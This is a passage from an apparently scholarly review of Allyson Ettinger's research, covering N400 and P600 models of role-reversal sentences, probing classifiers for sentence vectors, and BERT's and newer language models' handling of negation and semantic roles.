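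A less obvious problem is that the graded and threshold models treat cloze probabilities and cosines as being on the same scale. Both run from 0 to 1 once the few negative cosines are set to zero, but a cosine of .45 and a cloze probability of .45 needn't make a word equally easy to process. Suppose that 45% of people continue a sensible context with "served", while the reversed context has a max cloze of .2. The threshold model uses the cloze probability, .45, for the sensible sentence and the cosine, which averaged .486 in Chow's materials, for the reversed one. It would then predict that "served" is slightly easier to process in the reversed sentence. The lack of an effect for Chow's sentences may therefore be partly because these numbers happen to be similar in size.

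Ettinger identifies a clearer weakness in the final-word model. Chow and her co-authors also compared "which tenant the landlord had evicted" with "which realtor the landlord had evicted". The last noun and the verb are the same in both, so the model predicts equal N400s, but people showed a larger N400 in the realtor sentence. Ettinger suggests that earlier words might keep a weak influence, which would make the final-word model a version of the decaying-context model with a much steeper decay. She expected the threshold model to have a better chance with these sentences but left the test for future work.

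### A model of both brain responses

Li and Ettinger's 2023 model does cover this comparison, and it simulates the P600 as well. It treats reading as recovering a message that may contain errors. For a written sentence *s* and a possible intended sentence *m*,

$$P(m\mid s)\propto P(m)\,P(s\mid m)$$

*P*(*m*) is the plausibility of the intended sentence, which Li and Ettinger estimated with OpenAI's first GPT model. *P*(*s* | *m*) is higher when fewer changes would turn one sentence into the other. The model compares the literal sentence with one alternative and adopts whichever scores higher. In an invented example, the literal sentence has a plausibility of 1 and needs no changes, so it scores 1. If the alternative is 1.5 times as plausible and its similarity to the literal sentence is 0.8, it scores 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the model adopts it. The simulated N400 is smaller when the critical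 word is more probable in the adopted sentence, and the simulated P600 is larger when that sentence differs more in meaning from the literal one.

The simulation reproduced the human results in eight of nine experiments. For Chow's sentences, the model often replaced the reversed version with the sensible one, which produced a P600 effect but no N400 effect. For Ehrenhofer's sentences, it made fewer replacements, at similar rates in both versions, which produced an N400 effect but no P600 effect. In the experiment that used the tenant and realtor example, the model replaced about three quarters of the odd sentences, enough to produce a P600 effect. In the remaining quarter, the critical word fitted so badly that there was also an N400 effect.

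The model failed on sentences such as "The dusty tabletops were devouring", which raise only the N400 in people. It also predicted a P600, because GPT assigned a higher probability to "were devoured", even though that makes no more sense.

The success with Ehrenhofer's sentences may rest on a similar error. GPT often rated the reversed sentences as more probable than the sensible ones, whereas people gave the reversed sentences an average plausibility rating of 40 out of 100 and the sensible ones 87.9. The model seems to leave many reversals uncorrected because GPT doesn't detect that they are odd, while readers presumably leave them uncorrected for some other reason. Li and Ettinger also chose each alternative sentence by hand, which would be hard to do for ordinary text. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) develops their approach by dividing a word's surprisal into one part for the N400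 and another for the P600.

People often take "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog did the biting, which is more plausible. Some researchers argue that such mistakes arise only after the sentence has been understood. In *Event plausibility influences language comprehension in reversal anomalies*, Arkhipova, Vasishth and Rabovsky use brain responses and comprehension data to argue that plausibility affects comprehension itself.

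### Newer experiments on reversals

*A possible cure for 'N400 blindness' to role reversal anomalies in sentence comprehension*, a 2022 manuscript by Ehrenhofer, Lau and Phillips, reports the experiment that Ettinger had simulated. According to Li and Ettinger, the experiment found a larger N400 for reversed sentences and no significant P600 effect, which agrees with the report that the thesis relied on. In June 2025, other researchers were still citing it as a submitted manuscript.

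Other work suggests that the N400 effect is sensitive to how researchers run the experiment. Kyriaki, Schlesewsky and Bornkessel‐Schlesewsky (2020), in *Semantic reversal anomalies under the microscope*, found an N400 effect for typical English reversals, contrary to most earlier results. They also report that the readers' task changed the brain responses, and that the choice of statistical method affected whether an effect appeared.

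Support for the delay effect is mixed. In a 2024 study in Japanese, Nakamura and colleagues found that showing the words more slowly was enough to produce an N400 effect, which suggests that time itself matters. Stone and Rabovsky (2025), in *The role of syntactic and semantic cues in preventing temporary illusions*, tested 74 German speakers with sentences about a moderator inviting a guest. The sentences had either no added phrase before the verb, a neutral one such as "additionally", or a related one such as "to the panel show". Stone and Rabovsky conclude that a neutral delay helps readers notice the reversal, while a related phrase helps less because it strengthens the usual interpretation.

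But their main test did not show that the neutral delay made a difference. Overall, the N400 was 0.45 microvolts larger for reversed sentences, and the neutral delay changed this difference by an estimated 0.05 microvolts (95% interval from −0.39 to 0.30). Stone and Rabovsky calculated that even 200 participants would probably not have settled the question. The contrast Ettinger set out to explain could also be partly due to chance, because it is the difference between an effect in Chow's 24 readers and one in Ehrenhofer's 24.

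## Testing sentence vectors and language models

Averaging word vectors discards word order. This suited the simulations, but it is a serious fault in a machine that has to understand sentences. In chapter 6, Ettinger tests whether the more advanced sentence encoders of the time, which turn a sentence into a single vector, kept track of who did what to whom.

Engineers usually judged encoders by how well their vectors worked in tasks such as sentiment analysis, or by whether sentences that people rated as similar had similar vectors. Ettinger objects that success at a task depends on many things besides composition, and that similarity ratings are too coarse. People would probably rate "the man and the son slept" and "the man or the son slept" as very similar, although they mean different things.

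### Decoding vectors with a classifier

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because a brain recording is also a long list of numbers that nobody can simply read. One solution is multivariate pattern analysis. For example, researchers record activity in one brain region while people look at animate and inanimate objects, and label each recording accordingly. They train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the label, on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. If it labels the new recordings correctly, the region's activity contains information that separates the two groups. That information might be about something associated with animacy, such as a tendency to move, so researchers have to choose their objects carefully. In 2015 Frankland and Greene applied the method to people reading sentences such as "the dog chased the cat", and found regions that seemed to represent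 the doer and the receiver of the action.

Ettinger, Ahmed Elgohary and Resnik proposed in 2016 to do the same with sentence vectors. One of their example tasks was to decide whether the professor in a sentence does the recommending. The answer is yes for "the school hired the researcher that the professor recommended" and no for "the school hired the professor that the researcher recommended". Both sentences contain the same words, so the words alone can't give the answer. Word order can also mislead, because "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher" contains the string "the school recommended" even though the professor did the recommending.

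In a first trial, classifiers detected the word "school" in every encoder's vectors with 100% accuracy. When they had to decide whether the school performed the action, two averaging methods scored 48% and 49%, about the same as guessing, and a neural network called Skip-Thought scored 91%. But these sentences varied only between active and passive, so a simple rule about word order could have been enough to identify who performed the action.

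The full version appeared in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018), which Ettinger wrote with Elgohary, Phillips and Resnik. They had found it too hard to remove giveaway phrases such as "recommended by the professor" from a task about one fixed noun and verb. In the new version, the classifier receives a sentence vector plus codes for a noun and a verb, and decides whether that noun is the doer of that verb. In a second task, it receives the code for one verb and decides whether that verb is negated. In "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", only "help" is negated. The adverbs stop the classifier from relying on "not" directly before the verb.

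Ettinger and her co-authors generated the sentences with a program, so that they could express the same event in many constructions and know the right answer for each. For the role task, they tested the classifier only on noun-verb pairs that were not in its training data. They also used averaged vectors, which don't preserve word order, to check for unintended clues. If a classifier using these vectors beats 50% on a task that needs word order, the sentences must contain some other clue to the answer. A 2016 study by Adi and colleagues shows why this check is needed, because averaged vectors reached 70% on its test of word order. That study used natural text, in which some word orders are more common than others.

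Each classifier had one hidden layer and learned from 4,000 sentences, with another 1,000 for testing. The table gives its accuracy in percent for each encoder:

| Encoder | How it learns | Both words present | Word order | Semantic role | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vectors | Predicts neighbouring words | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Denoising autoencoder | Restores scrambled sentences | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
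| Skip-Thought, one-way | Predicts adjacent sentences | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-Thought, two-way | Same, also reading backwards | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | Judges whether one sentence follows from another | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The negation scores overstate how well the encoders capture negation, because an encoder can get them by linking "not" to the next verb, whatever comes between. Ettinger concedes that the task measures this link more than the meaning of "not". The two-way Skip-Thought result fits her explanation, since a program that reads backwards reaches the verb before the "not". Each half of that encoder's vector is also shorter, which may have lowered its score. No such shortcut works for roles, where the best encoder scored only about 14 points above guessing. InferSent did no better than an average of word vectors, although it was trained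 to judge what follows from a sentence, which ought to require knowing who did what.

With three hidden layers in the classifier, the role score rose to 73.7% for the autoencoder and 68.5% for both versions of Skip-Thought, but InferSent stayed at 50%. Newer models scored within the same range. Ettinger's November 2019 talk at Johns Hopkins University, *NLP representations from a perspective of human cognition* (Ettinger, 2019), included role scores that Davis Yoshida had obtained for three language models: 68.6% for ELMo, 63.0% for BERT and 61.4% for GPT. These were the best results from several ways of extracting a vector.

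### What a probing classifier can show

Researchers now call such a tool a probing classifier, and the main worry about it is that it may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Alongside a real task, such as naming each word's part of speech, they set a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label. A classifier can only succeed at this by memorising words. They then calculate

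$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear classifier using ELMo vectors scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored almost the same on parts of speech, 97.3%, but it can memorise more, so it also scored 92.8% on the control and its selectivity was only 4.5.

Ettinger's classifier was also a network with a hidden layer, and Hewitt and Liang cite the 2018 paper as an example of the type. Her controls deal with only part of the problem. The classifier could not have memorised noun and verb pairs that were not in its training data, but the averaged vectors contain no word order, so its failure on them can't show what a classifier could compute from vectors that do. This makes the 73.7% from the deeper classifier hard to interpret, and Ettinger doubts that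 it reflects roles in the vectors as such. The low scores are easier to interpret, because when a fairly powerful classifier fails, the information is probably missing or hard to extract.

Other papers have questioned control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the vectors, which also accounts for how hard the task is to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that questions a language model through a prompt scored 74.48% on a control task. That score suggests the method is unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite, so the paper disputes the assumption that vectors can't help with random labels. Control tasks are still used despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting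 models, recommends measuring selectivity, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports it for every classifier in its main results.

Even if a selective classifier finds information in a model's vectors, the model may not use it. This mattered less for the encoders of 2018, which engineers built to supply vectors to other programs that would read them much as the classifier did. It matters more for a language model, whose vectors are steps towards its own predictions. Testing whether the model uses the information requires altering its internal workings and checking whether its answers change.

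### From brain data to tests of BERT

BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words, produces a vector for every word at every layer. Ettinger pointed out in the 2019 talk that there was little reason to expect any particular vector to contain the sentence's meaning, so she tested BERT's predictions instead. In *What BERT Is Not* (2020), she built three diagnostics from human experiments in which the N400 had diverged from cloze probability.

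In the thesis, these departures were the data to be explained. Here they mark places where a predictor that relies on shallow cues is likely to go wrong, and the standard for a good answer is what people say when they have time to think. Ettinger states that the aim is not to find out whether BERT processes language as people do. The three sets are:

- CPRAG-102 tests commonsense inference with 34 of Federmeier and Kutas's stories, each with its three endings.
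- ROLE-88 tests role reversal with 44 pairs of sentences from the waitress experiment by Chow and colleagues.
- NEG-136 tests negation with 72 simple items, such as "A robin is not a" followed by "bird" or "tree", and 64 items from Nieuwland and Kuperberg.

The simple negation items come from the 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, but the thesis's bibliography lists a 1985 paper by Fischler and others.

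Accuracy is the share of contexts in which people's favourite word is among the model's top predictions. For the simple negation items, the correct word is the true category, and only the affirmative sentences count, because "A robin is not a" could continue in countless ways. Sensitivity is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the good completion a higher probability than the bad one. For role reversal, this means comparing the probability of "served" in the two orders. A stricter version requires a difference of more than .01. The table gives percentages for the smaller BERT, with 110 million parameters, and then the larger, with 340 million:

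| Diagnostic | Correct word in top five | Good completion more probable | More probable by over .01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense inference | 52.9 / 52.9 | 73.5 / 79.4 | 44.1 / 58.8 |
| Role reversal | 27.3 / 37.5 | 75.0 / 86.4 | 31.8 / 43.2 |
| Simple affirmative sentences | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | All but one / all |
| Simple negated sentences | Not measured | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Some of the commonsense successes came from word association. When Ettinger shuffled the words in the first sentence of each story, the larger model's top-five accuracy fell from 52.9% to 39.2%. The items it still got right often contained a telltale word, such as "touchdown". Without such a word, its predictions could be absurd. For a story in which a man needs to cut lumber and asks to borrow something from his neighbour, it predicted "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment".

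In the role-reversal test, both models ranked "served" first whether the waitress or the customer was the subject, but the larger model gave it a probability .6 higher when the waitress was the subject. The larger model also seems to have used both nouns, because replacing either one with a generic word cut its top-five accuracy from 37.5% to around 20%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by less than five points. Ettinger concludes that BERT was sensitive to word order but lacked enough information about typical events, or about what the roles imply.

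The paper became known for its negation result. BERT gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in all 18 negated comparisons, for example ranking "bird" above "tree" after "A robin is not a". With Nieuwland and Kuperberg's natural sentences, the larger model gave the true word a higher probability in every negated comparison, though there were only eight. With their less natural negated sentences, it was again wrong every time. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences were easier because similar statements are common in BERT's training text, and that learning to predict words may be a poor way to learn what "not" means.

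Even a perfect predictor of English text might fail this test by ranking "bird" above "tree" after "A robin is not a", because people rarely write that a robin is not a tree. The score shows that BERT's predictions did not follow truth, which is a fair thing to measure, but it can't show whether BERT failed to process the "not" or reasonably predicted what people would write. BERT's predictions resembled the N400 brain response on negation, but on role reversal they usually reflected a distinction that was absent from the N400.

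### Small test sets and larger ones

Ettinger warns that the sets are small and that different wordings might give different results. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) similarly argues that although experts construct psycholinguistic materials carefully, there are often too few to support statistical conclusions about a model.

In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) used GPT-3 to expand the role-reversal set from 44 pairs to 750 and the simple negation set from 18 pairs to 750. They made another 770 negation pairs from a template. The larger BERT's top-five accuracy fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on role reversal, and from 100% to 53.8% on the affirmative sentences written by GPT-3. They also calculated that the chance of detecting a real difference between the two best models rose from .26 to .72 for role reversal and from .01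 to 1.00 for the GPT-3 negation set.

They report that BERT was more sensitive to negation on the larger sets, but they define sensitivity differently, as the share of pairs in which adding "not" changes the model's top prediction. A change from "bird" to "robin" would count, although "A robin is not a robin" is false. The larger BERT's 40.3% on the GPT-3 set therefore doesn't contradict the earlier score of zero.

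A worse problem with the new role-reversal set is that its sentences have no clear answer. When Shivagunde and colleagues asked people to complete a sample of them, people's first answers matched the intended word only 10% of the time, and agreement between two people was .07 on a scale where 0 means chance. GPT-3 generated these items but got only 24.6% of them right even with five guesses, which is hard to call a failure when people don't agree on the answers either. The original items at least came with cloze data showing how far people agreed.

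### How far the tests grew out of the thesis

The 2019 talk is the best evidence that Ettinger saw this as one line of work. It covers the classifier tests, the N400 simulation with averaged vectors and the BERT diagnostics, and Ettinger connects them using a point from chapter 1, that language machines often resemble the early stages of human comprehension more than its endpoint. Yoshida's tests also carry out a plan from the end of chapter 6 to try the classifier tasks on more models.

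The simulations probably suggested the diagnostics, but this is an inference. The future plans in chapters 6 and 7 don't mention using N400 materials to test machines. They propose better classifier tasks, simulations of more human experiments, and new composition models. Some of the classifier tasks would test the meaning of negation, using the fact that "not closed" means "open". NEG-136 addresses the meaning of negation in a different way, and Li and Ettinger's 2023 model of the N400 and P600 extends the simulations. Neither the talk nor *What BERT Is Not* offers a new composition model.

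Two other studies from 2020 continue themes of the thesis. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz examined whether BERT shows semantic priming, the subject of the second half of chapter 3. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, by Yu and Ettinger, extends the question of composition to phrases and cites the 2016 classifier proposal.

### Newer models

Negation still causes errors in models much newer than BERT. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. The models were right on 91.8% to 96.5% of the positive prompts but only 45.2% to 57.6% of the negated ones. Yet adding "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction at least 95% of the time. The researchers then disabled attention, the mechanism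 that brings in information from earlier words. When they did this in the later layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64.2% and 68.7%. So part of the trouble is that later processing overrides information the model already has, which a probing classifier alone could not have revealed.

Commercial models make similar mistakes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that models had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. Open-source models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them. These are not the most capable models of late 2026, and the questions are as unnatural as "A robin is not a tree", so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. Wording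 also mattered in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which found very different accuracy when the same negation was written as "not" and as a prefix.

The two negation studies reached different conclusions about what happens inside the models. Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase, so "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". The models also suppress "gas", but to a lesser extent. Building a representation of the negated phrase would be composition in Ettinger's sense. Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the original answer and promote a default alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris" for capitals, without using the original answer to determine what to exclude.

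*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) adapted role-reversal sentences from human experiments, including the waitress and the customer, and found that models were only weakly sensitive to who did what. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors of sentence pairs in four large language models. Similarity between vectors reflected shared syntax but not whether the same person was the doer, whereas people's similarity judgements did reflect the roles. The researchers found little role information in any subset of the vectors' numbers, much as Ettinger had in 2018. But some attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, identified the roles reliably whatever the syntax. A test of sentence vectors alone can therefore miss information that is elsewhere in the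 model.
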